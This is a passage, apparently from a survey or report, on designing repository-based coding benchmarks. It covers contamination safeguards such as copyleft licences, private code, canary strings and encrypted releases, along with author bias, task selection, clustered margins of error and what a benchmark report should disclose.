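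A new task remains unseen only until developers train the next model. Dobrovolskii and colleagues published the reference patches and the agents' trajectories, which lets others check their work but also makes the answers available for training. New repositories can also contain older code that models have already memorised, so a recent date does not guarantee that the code is new.

### Copyleft licences

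Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce contamination in *SWE-Bench Pro* through their choice of repositories. The Scale AI benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Code | Access to tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open source, copyleft | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open source, copyleft | Scale only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scale only |

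The benchmark includes at most 100 tasks from any repository, so no project can dominate it as Django dominates SWE-bench Verified. It also excludes changes of only a few lines.

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, lets anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a modified version must do so under the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this makes companies unlikely to train commercial models on such code. Scale Labs calls the licence a "legal deterrent" on its *SWE-Bench Pro* web page. The safeguard takes little effort, and the tasks can stay public. But a developer who believes that copyright law permits training on any public code has no reason to leave copyleft code out.

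Some developers do filter by licence, as The Stack v2 team did. Models also recalled less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's memory probe, although Pro's longer patches could also explain the difference.

*AgentSeal*, an audit of all 731 public tasks, found that the gold patch was visible in the project's main branch for about 75 percent of them. Keeping these answers out of training data therefore depends heavily on developers respecting the licence. A crawler that ignored licences would collect a similar share of the answers from this benchmark as from SWE-bench Verified, where 78.9 percent of the fixes were found in The Stack v2.

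The audit also found text from the gold patches of 234 tasks (32 percent) in other repositories, including forks, course projects and software for running benchmarks. A filter that looks for licences may let through code copied without its licence file. But the audit had no dates for these copies, and some may have appeared after developers trained the models.

The audit found the hidden test code for 148 tasks (20 percent) in public pull requests. The true share is probably higher, because Deng and colleagues took the public set's tests from the projects' public commits. A match in the audit tool's own index of collected code is stronger evidence of overlap, but only 12 tasks had one.

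The audit also lists 76 source repositories as probably included in The Stack v2, but the public set comes from only 11 repositories, so 76 may be the number of tasks instead.

The audit in *AgentSeal* shows that choosing copyleft repositories is not enough to keep their fixes out of crawlers' reach. However, *AgentSeal* cautions that public availability does not prove that any model trained on a task or memorised it.

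### Private code and held-out tasks

Code that has never been on the public internet is much harder for a crawler to collect. Deng and colleagues bought access to startups' codebases for the commercial set. The table compares success rates on the commercial tasks with those on the public set. The public-set rates come from runs limited to 50 steps.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
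|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Scale Labs presents the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation. Exposure and familiarity could contribute to the drop, but so could harder tasks or less documentation. If the tasks are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.1's drop runs from about −0.5 to +10 points, so that drop could be due to chance. On the same assumption, GPT-5's drop at the high setting is clearly above zero.

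Differences in test conditions can make the drop look much larger. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7 percent on the public set and 9.1 percent on the commercial set, but the public-set runs had looser limits. Morph lists Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5 percent on the public set and 51.5 percent on the commercial set. These figures are more comparable because Scale used the same supporting program on both sets.

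The held-out set protects less against contamination than the commercial set. Its tasks are secret, but they come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the fixes anyway. The set is more useful for detecting whether developers have trained on the published tasks. If they have, scores on the public set should rise faster than scores on the held-out set. With this many tasks in each set, a difference of about 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance. But Scale Labs does not plan to publish held-out results on its leaderboards.

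Designers can also write new tasks for public code. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describes 100 change requests that engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, each with a secret reference solution. The solution is therefore not in the project's later history, although a model may still have learned a lot about the project in training. Pigott released 24 tasks for others to inspect and held back 76. Comparing scores on the two groups would detect only the largest leaks. With pass-or-fail grading and scores near 50 percent, the difference would have to exceed about 23 points to be distinguishable from chance, though partial credit may lower that threshold somewhat.

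Such tasks are expensive because experts have to write them. OpenAI considers the expense increasingly necessary and has asked academics and other companies to invest in private benchmarks too.

### What secrecy costs

Because SWE-bench Pro's public set is open, the Center for AI Safety could rerun it. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 solved 54.7 percent of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex program, compared with the 57.7 percent OpenAI had reported. With a simpler program that gave the model only a command line, it solved 50.5 percent. Scale cannot release the commercial code for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot rerun the tasks built on that code.

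Outsiders also cannot check the commercial set for faulty tasks. OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the public tasks broken, and if the commercial set had the same rate, about 83 of its 276 tasks would be broken. A higher rate of broken tasks could also explain some of the drop in scores on private code.

Secrecy about a benchmark's repositories can hinder developers who want to avoid contamination. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company checked that its training tasks shared no repositories with SWE-bench Pro. A developer cannot run this check against a held-out set whose repository names are secret.

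Private tasks can still leak when the benchmark's owner uses them. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the owner has to send the developer the issue and parts of the code. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping this material or training on it, but the owner has few ways to check.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail with audit results, leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaned subset. The owner of a private benchmark could publish much of this without releasing the code, but readers would still have to trust the owner's account unless an independent auditor also had access.

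### Little-known repositories

An obscure project has fewer forks and less discussion online, so its code should appear fewer times in training data. *SWE-QA-Pro* therefore uses obscure repositories, with 260 questions about 26 of them. The questions cover 48 topics, which came from sorting about 1.7 million issues. Claude Code, a coding agent, explored the repositories and wrote questions on each topic. People then answered the questions themselves and corrected the reference answers.

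They also removed questions that models could answer without the repository. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question several times with no access to the code, and a judge model graded the answers. The difficulty of question q is

difficulty(q) = −average over the models of (s − μ) / σ

where s is a model's average score on that question, μ is its average over all questions, and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. If the three models score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations above their own averages on a question, its difficulty is −0.9, which marks it as a candidate for removal.

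On the remaining questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 13 points higher when it could explore the code than when it answered directly. The same model helped choose the questions, which weakens the evidence from this gap. Removing questions it had answered well without the code would lower its direct score even if some of those answers had been lucky. Testing a model that took no part in the filtering would be fairer.

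The difficulty measure is also relative, so it ranks some questions as hard even if the models know a lot about all of them. It cannot distinguish a remembered detail from a good guess, and may therefore remove fair questions that an experienced programmer could answer from general knowledge.

"Little-known" is also a loose description, since the repositories include yt-dlp, a very widely used video downloader. The memory test in *BOBA* showed that obscurity does not guarantee protection against contamination.

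*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find the problems that human reviewers found in 350 pull requests. To limit contamination, Kumar collected pull requests from a six-month window, favoured GPL-licensed repositories and excluded pull requests that closely resembled material from known benchmarks.

Kumar also scored repositories out of 100 and took points away from those with many stars. But popularity accounted for only 10 points, and a repository needed 60 to qualify, so a famous project could lose all 10 and still enter the benchmark.

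As another safeguard, Kumar included problems that a model can find only by tracing connections between files. These make up 43 of the 350 pull requests. Kumar argues that a memorised patch would not reveal such a problem, although a memorised review comment could. Kumar did not measure how much any of the safeguards helped, but accepts that some risk remains and recommends testing each model on pull requests merged after its training cutoff.

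### Canary strings and passwords

A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that model developers can search for it and exclude those files from training. Adding one takes little effort. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had one in every file, but its tasks still entered GPT-4's training data. Roberts and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of enforcement, since a canary works only if developers know about it and choose to comply.

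A canary in the files of a repository benchmark such as SWE-bench would not mark the original projects' source code, such as Django's, which contains the fixes. The canary is also lost when someone copies a task into an article without it, or when a model rewrites the task as synthetic data.

A canary can still help detect contamination. If a model can reproduce a long random number from the canary, its training data almost certainly included that number. This does not prove that the data included the tasks, because the number might have come from an article about the canary.

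OpenAI recommends that developers strictly filter training data for canary strings and that benchmark authors password-protect their files. Authors can publish the tasks in an encrypted archive and put the password next to it. People can open the archive, but a crawler that collects ordinary text cannot read its contents.

Unlike a canary, encryption does not depend on the developer's cooperation. It fails once someone posts the unpacked files or prints the solutions in an article, as OpenAI did. No experiment has measured how much encryption reduces contamination. It may work best together with a canary, which would still mark the files after someone unpacked them.

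### Rewritten tasks

Designers can leave the original task in the training data and test on a changed version. Rewording the issue alone has little effect, and Chen and colleagues lowered scores more by changing the names in the repository.

A larger change to a task can make the memorized answer wrong. For example, a designer could rewrite the Django task that needs the parameter `edit_only` so that the issue clearly specifies a parameter called `existing_only`. A model that repeated the old patch would fail, but one that followed the new instructions could still reuse the patch by changing the name, so a better version would also require different behaviour.

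It is difficult to change a task without making it unfair or giving away the solution. Dobrovolskii and colleagues let a model replace hints about the solution with a marker, which would hide a suggestion like Grosse's username pattern. Later revisions could add clarifications but not change the rest of the text. Dobrovolskii and colleagues acknowledge that even these limited changes may alter what a task requires.

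Revising the tests can affect scores more than contamination does. On 63 tasks with unchanged descriptions, the same patches from Claude Opus 5.5 passed 29.1 percent of the time with the old tests and 67.2 percent with the repaired ones. The repairs were meant to make the tests fairer, so the rise is not a fault in itself. But someone comparing scores on original and rewritten tasks could easily mistake the effect of changed tests for an effect of memorization.

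Human review does not fully solve this problem. Two engineers independently checked 65 tasks from different stages of the pipeline and agreed on whether a task was faulty in only 40 cases, little better than chance. After discussion, they judged 51 of the 65 faulty.

### Which routes each safeguard blocks

A model trained on clean data can still find an answer during the test, through the project's history or the web. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests finding and fixing bugs in web applications, therefore withholds the repository history, issue, pull request and reference patch, and blocks outbound network access.

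The table covers only routes into training data. Its entry for new tasks holds only if the designer knows the model's true cutoff. The safeguards in the last two rows can reduce how much a model benefits from exposure, but they do not block any route.

| Safeguard | Project code and its copies | Issues, pull requests and release notes | Copies of the benchmark | Synthetic data and training environments |
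|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the cutoff | Yes, except for older copied code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyleft licence | If developers comply | If developers comply | No | If developers comply |
| Private commercial code | While secret | While secret | While secret | While secret |
| Held-out tasks from public repositories | No | No | While secret | Partly |
| New secret tasks for public code | Answers, but not familiarity | Answers, but not familiarity | While secret | Answers, but not familiarity |
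| Little-known repositories | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Canary string | No | No | If developers filter | No |
| Password-protected release | No | No | Until someone reposts the files | No |
| Removing questions that models answer without the code | No | No | No | No |
| Rewritten or altered tasks | No | No | No | No |

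## Choosing authors, questions and repositories so that results generalise

A benchmark that stays out of training data can still be a poor guide to how a system will perform elsewhere. If a company writes 500 secret questions about its own payroll program, no model will have trained on them, but they will all use the company's vocabulary and concern a single codebase. To learn how a system would perform at other companies, the designer needs questions by other authors about other repositories.

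### Starting from the claim

The designer first has to decide which repositories, users and tasks the result should apply to. A claim that a tool helps the six maintainers of a booking program find code should be tested with questions from those six people about that program. If the claim is that the tool helps support staff understand their company's software, the test needs many companies, staff who have never read the code, and problems that come up in support work.

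Many designers collect tasks that are easy to grade and decide afterwards what the score means. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, Brand and Denain report that about 87 percent of the tasks are bug fixes, that reviewers expected around 90 percent to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Requiring each fix to come with a change to the project's tests and removing unclear issues both favoured small fixes. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in Python projects, but weak evidence about whether it can design a new feature from a vague request.

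Removing faulty tasks can shift the mix further. Dobrovolskii and colleagues note that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small changes, which is one reason they repaired faulty tasks instead of discarding them.

A designer can check for such shifts by comparing the selected tasks with the rejected ones. *RealSWE* (2026) did this after turning 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro into realistic user requests. With the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9 percent of the selected tasks and 63.0 percent of the 848 rejected ones. The selected tasks also had larger patches. The selection had therefore produced a harder set, and scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the two original benchmarks.

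### Finding people who have not seen the schema

The simplest way to keep the schema's names out of the questions is to recruit question writers who have never seen those names. For the booking program, a designer could give support staff the running program and a real customer complaint, but not the code, the table names or the tool's categories, and let them ask whatever they need to know to reply. The designer can then compare the schema mention rate in the staff's questions with the rate in the maintainers' questions.

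Questions from real use are often better still, because nobody wrote them for a test. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds tasks from sessions in which developers programmed with an AI system. Models attempted 239 of these tasks 36 times each and never solved 61 of them.

Real sessions also introduce selection effects. They come only from people who already use such tools, and those people may have stopped asking for things the tools do badly. A request can also depend on earlier parts of the conversation, as in "Do the same for the other form". A designer who rewrites such a request so that it makes sense alone becomes one of its authors. Keeping the original wording next to the edited version lets others see how much changed.

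### Separating the people who write, answer and grade

If one person writes the question, the answer and the grading rules, the same assumptions can affect all three. A maintainer who thinks of refunds in terms of `RefundPolicy` may name the class in the question, explain it in the answer and take points off any solution that leaves it out.

A user can write the question, and a maintainer who did not help word it can find the answer in the code. A third person then writes the grading rules, which let an answer leave out any name the user would not need. A second maintainer can answer a sample of the questions without seeing the first maintainer's answers. If the two maintainers disagree, the question may have more than one good answer, and the grading rules should allow for that.

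The same separation makes sense for language models. In Longtail-SWE, the benchmark by Dobrovolskii and colleagues, three judge models had to approve every task. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, were also evaluated on the benchmark and solved 71.5 and 63.7 percent of the tasks. They may have had an advantage if they approved tasks whose requirements matched their reading of the issue.

Qwen 3.8 27B, which solved 42.7 percent of the tasks, was probably at a disadvantage because Dobrovolskii and colleagues used it to measure difficulty and removed most of the tasks it solved in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first with 81.5 percent, helped revise tests and descriptions after the first evaluation. This is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap between the two models, but it makes small differences in score hard to interpret. A designer can avoid the problem by building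 the benchmark with models that will not appear in the ranking.

### Fixing the questions before tuning

Developers often look at a benchmark's questions more critically after their tool has failed some of them. Suppose a tool answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The developers review the 40 failures, decide that 10 were unfair and remove them, which raises the score to 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. If they had also reviewed the 60 successes and removed a quarter of those as unfair, the score would have stayed at 60 percent, or 45 out of 75.

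The team should therefore finalise the questions, answers and grading rules before anyone tunes the tool. To prove when it did so without revealing the questions, it can save everything in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

Banning all later changes is impractical because some faults appear only when systems attempt the tasks. After their evaluation, Dobrovolskii and colleagues used 5,688 stored attempts to look for faults and dropped 35 of 237 tasks. They regraded the stored patches whenever they changed a test and ran new attempts whenever they changed a description. They published the original and revised versions, so others can measure how much the revisions changed the scores. Reviewers who don't know which systems passed a task would reduce the risk of bias further.

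### Keeping some authors and repositories for the final test

A tool can adapt to the habits of the people who write its questions, so new questions from the same people don't fully test it. Abdellatif and colleagues handled this fairly well in their study of MSRBot, a chatbot that answers questions about a project's history. They trained the bot on phrasings from their own brainstorming session, then let two developers use it for a week and trained it on the developers' questions too. The 12 participants in the final test had not seen any of those questions.

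One participant wrote a date as "27th May 2018", and the bot failed because its training had not covered that format. When another request with dates in this style failed, the participant switched to "27/5/2018" and the bot understood. The original authors could easily have missed the problem in a final test, because they would probably have kept writing dates in their usual way.

A team can hold back repositories at the same time. Say eight people write questions about ten repositories. The developers tune the tool with questions from five of the people about six of the repositories. The other three people and four repositories are for the final test only. In this hypothetical example, the tool's scores might be:

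| | Repositories used for tuning | New repositories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authors used for tuning | 78% | 66% |
| New authors | 70% | 58% |

New authors lower the score by 8 points and new repositories by 12. If the claim is about new customers with their own code, the relevant result is 58 percent. The other cells help the developers decide whether to work on the tool's handling of language or of unfamiliar code. If they tune the tool again after seeing the final results, they need new authors and repositories for the next test.

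### How FrontierCode uses maintainers

For some claims, maintainers are the right task authors. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change into the project. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 developers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks about the 36 open-source repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

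Most benchmarks of this kind pair one issue with one pull request. The FrontierCode maintainers chose their tasks by hand from series of related pull requests and from free-form requests. Their task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and come with the project's rules on testing, formatting and style, so the model gets roughly the information a human contributor would have.

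Each maintainer also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 6 of 10 points, a solution that meets all of them and earns half of the remaining points scores 0.8.

Besides hidden tests, the criteria include the project's build and style checks, limits on which files a patch may change or how large it may be, and a language model's judgement of code quality. One check runs the tests written by the evaluated model on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. If they pass there, they would not have caught the bug.

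To find grading errors, the maintainer acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong solution accepted. The maintainer then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the criteria if they reject it. This second step could have exposed the fault in the pylint task, because a valid patch with any function name other than `get_annotation` would have failed.

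Each maintainer also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100 percent. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and the researchers solve a random subset themselves. These reviews matter because the maintainer otherwise does nearly everything, including choosing the alternative solution that has to pass, and someone outside the project might think of a different one.

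Some valid solutions will always differ from the reference in names or wording. To handle this, FrontierCode uses a tool called mutagent, which has a language model edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the solution. For the pylint task, it could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the solution's name for the function and then run them as usual. This keeps the task author's choice of name from affecting the result without asking a model to judge the whole patch. However, the editing model could change an expected result instead of a name, which could let a faulty patch pass.

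Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer grading errors than in SWE-bench Pro, but they describe this figure in one place as a lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions and in another as a reduction in both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions. They give no separate error rate for the adapted tests.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. These figures imply about 87 percent on the easiest 50. Scores varied this much even though all the tasks came from the same group of maintainers, so a benchmark with well-chosen authors still needs a mix of tasks that matches the claim it is used to support.

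### A rule about warning messages

In one FrontierCode task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, a maintainer's preference decides the result. The model must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` to a message and always prints it to standard error, and then use that function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to standard error.

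Users would see the same text either way. The difference would matter if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, because the first line would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. That is a sensible engineering argument, but the task description does not mention multi-line messages. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could have asked for the change in one comment. The benchmark instead gives the patch zero, the same score as a patch that does not compile.

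Zero is the right score if the benchmark is meant to measure whether this maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, because the maintainer knows how the project's logging is likely to change and will have to maintain the code. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether the code would be good in any project, the maintainer's rule is a task-author bias unless most other maintainers would also insist on it.

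A designer could find out whether a blocker reflects local preferences by showing it to maintainers of other projects, without telling them which models had failed it. The designer could then report two pass rates, one using all the blockers and one using only those that most of the outside maintainers support. If a model passed 40 percent of the tasks on the first and 52 percent on the second, the 12-point difference would depend on local preferences. Some disagreement is likely even among maintainers of the same project, as METR's study of maintainers showed.

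### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws its tasks from 55 percent more repositories, or about 56 if the baseline is the original 36. The tasks have 43 percent more blockers. Reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
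| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Adding blockers lowers scores even if a model is just as likely to meet each one. With seven independent blockers, a model that meets each one 90 percent of the time passes 48 percent of tasks. With ten, it passes 35 percent. Cognition counts the wider spread between models as an advantage, but the spread alone cannot show whether the new criteria measure good engineering or the authors' preferences.

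Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough solution fixes both. This requirement is unstated, like those in overly strict tests, but a careful programmer can discover it by reading the repository. To check whether a criterion can be discovered this way, a designer could give engineers from other projects only the request and the code, and ask them to list everything a good solution should do. If none of them lists the criterion, it probably comes from the author.

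In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution also differs from the change the project merged, up from 60 percent in version 1.0. Cognition altered many of these solutions after finding faults in the originals. The alterations may also make memorising a project's fix less useful, but only where the grading criteria reject the original fix. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the first version's tasks.

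Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model, made by training Kimi K3 further, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026). If that training had suited only version 1.1 of Cognition's benchmark, most of SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 should have disappeared on version 2.0, which came out seven weeks after the model. The lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. This is reassuring, but Cognition built both versions by much the same method, so the comparison cannot rule out a bias toward SWE-2 in both.

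An independent run would be better evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it does not provide one. It also notes that Cognition runs models in different supporting programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the scores partly reflect differences between those programs.

### Giving both tools both sets of questions

When the builders of a tool write its test, a crossed comparison can measure how much they gain from it. The tool and a baseline, such as ordinary text search, both answer a set of questions from maintainers and a set from outsiders. The grading rules have to be the same for both sets. Suppose these are the results:

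| | Maintainers' questions | Outsiders' questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool | 80% | 60% |
| Baseline | 55% | 50% |
| Tool's lead | 25 points | 10 points |

The effect of who asked is

(80 − 55) − (60 − 50) = 15 points

Testing only the tool would have shown a 20-point drop on the outsiders' questions, but the baseline also dropped 5 points, perhaps because those questions are harder for any system. The other 15 points are an advantage over the baseline that the tool has only when maintainers ask the questions.

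If maintainers will ask 30 percent of the questions in practice, the expected lead is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5 points. A company whose users are all maintainers can expect a lead of 25 points.

Maintainers and outsiders may ask about different topics and word their questions differently. To separate these effects, a designer can give both groups the same situations, such as a refund that a customer did not receive, and let each person word the question. If the tool's lead is still 15 points larger with maintainers, wording is the likely cause. If the difference shrinks to 5 points, most of it came from the choice of topics.

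The comparison needs a fairly large number of questions because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 questions in each set and independent results, the 15-point effect has a margin of error of about 19 points. Distinguishing an effect of that size from zero would take roughly 155 questions in each set. The margin is usually smaller when both systems answer the same questions, and larger when a few authors write most of them.

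When an evaluation compares two competing tools, the builders of each can write a set of questions, and independent users can write a third. If each tool outperforms the other on its own builders' questions, the users' set is the best guide to which one to buy.

### How many repositories stand behind a score

Because a model's results on tasks from the same repository tend to be similar, statisticians calculate an effective size, the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise score:

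effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of tasks per repository, and r is the correlation between results within a repository. If r is 0, the tasks are independent and the effective size is n. If r is 1, each repository counts as a single task.

If r = 0.2 and each repository contributes the same number of tasks, 500 tasks from 12 repositories count as about 55 independent tasks, while FrontierCode's original 150 tasks from 36 repositories count as about 92.

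SWE-bench Verified has a smaller effective size than it would if its repositories were equal in size, because Django supplies a large share of the tasks. When repositories differ in size, m is the repository size averaged over tasks, so the largest repositories count most. If one repository supplies 230 of the 500 tasks and the other 11 share the rest equally, m is 119 and the effective size is about 20.

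| Tasks and repositories | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 tasks, 12 equal repositories | 165 | 99 | 55 |
| 500 tasks, 12 repositories, one with 230 tasks | 72 | 39 | 20 |
| 150 tasks, 36 equal repositories | 129 | 114 | 92 |

For a score near 50 percent, an effective sample size of 20 gives a margin of error of about 22 points, compared with 4 points for 500 independent tasks. Adding tasks from the same repositories hardly helps. If 500 tasks are split equally among 12 repositories, and results within a repository have a correlation of r = 0.2, the effective size is 55. Doubling the number of tasks raises it only to 57, while spreading the original 500 over 24 repositories raises it to 101.

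The value 0.2 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate r by comparing the variation between repositories with the variation within them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines this split for pull requests by coding agents and by people. The formula is an approximation, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). When two models attempt the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their results. This correlation may be smaller because both models do poorly on the same hard projects.

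Tasks by the same author can also form a cluster. If 20 people had each written an equal share of FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and r were 0.2 within an author's tasks, the effective sample size would be 65 instead of 92.

Repeated attempts at a task add even less information than extra tasks from the same repository. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the correlation between attempts at the same task was at least 0.71 in all four settings studied. At that value, the 2,500 results from five attempts at each of 500 independent tasks are worth about 650 independent results.

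Whether to make the correction depends on the claim. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises the statistical literature as showing that whether to cluster data depends on how researchers sampled it, and that correlation within groups does not by itself justify clustering. Researchers who only want to know how a model does on the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified can treat them as fixed, but if they want to generalise to other repositories, they have a sample of 12.

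### Calculating the margin of error

A common method is clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmarks with groups of related questions. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, below which these standard errors tend to be too small. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested.

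Another method is to resample whole repositories. A program draws 12 repositories at random from the benchmark's 12, with repeats allowed, and calculates the score on all their tasks. It repeats this thousands of times. Django would be missing from about 35 percent of these draws and would appear at least twice in about 26 percent, so the spread of scores shows how much the score depends on one project. For one comparison between groups of tasks in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, the difference was −2.3 points and this method gave an interval of −13.6 to +13.5.

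*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two ways of running the model Qwen3.6 and also counts the repositories in which each does better. On SWE-bench Verified, one of them solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks, but it was ahead in only six of 11 repositories and tied in the other five (p = 0.06). On SWE-bench Pro, its gain was smaller, at 13.0 points, but appeared in all 11 repositories (p = 0.006). The SWE-bench Pro result is stronger evidence that the gain would carry over to other repositories.

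These calculations treat the repositories as a random sample from the target population. Popular Python projects are not a random sample of private business software, and a margin of error does not account for that difference.

### What to disclose

To judge whether a benchmark score applies to them, readers need to know how the benchmark's designers chose its authors and repositories. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten benchmarks for AI agents against 13 reporting standards, and none met them all. Eight had no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The standards cover matters such as statistical significance and private test sets, but not who wrote the questions.

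Benchmarks also differ in the details they give for each task. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) examined seven benchmarks. Six name each task's repository, but only two give the task's difficulty, and they categorise tasks in different ways.

A report on a repository benchmark should include the following:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
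| Claim | The repositories, users and tasks to which the result should apply, and important groups that the benchmark leaves out |
| Authors | How many people or models wrote the questions, answers and grading rules, who did more than one of these jobs, and who has an interest in the result |
| Questions | Where they came from, what the authors had seen of the schema, the schema mention rate, and how many candidates the designers rejected and why |
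| Timing | When the questions were final, when tuning began, and how later revisions changed the scores |
| Final test | Which authors and repositories played no part in tuning |
| Repositories | The number of tasks from each, their size and language, and the dates of the fixes |
| Prior knowledge | Closed-book scores and the results of any memory probes |
| Grading | Error rates for wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected, and which rules reflect one project's preferences |
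| Results | Scores for each repository and group of authors, margins of error with repositories as the unit, the supporting program and the number of attempts |
| Baselines | Results for people, for a simple method such as text search, and for a system that does nothing |

A baseline that does nothing is worth including. Zhu and colleagues found that such a system passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Those tasks asked for changes that the rules forbid, such as altering a non-refundable ticket, and the grading checked only that the booking had stayed the same.

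Scores for each repository are useful even to readers who disagree with the designer's choice of claim. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 40 percent in each of the other 11 repositories. Its overall score is about 49 percent, but its average across repositories is 42 percent. A team that works on Django would use the 60 percent figure, while a company with private code would do better to start from the 42 percent average.
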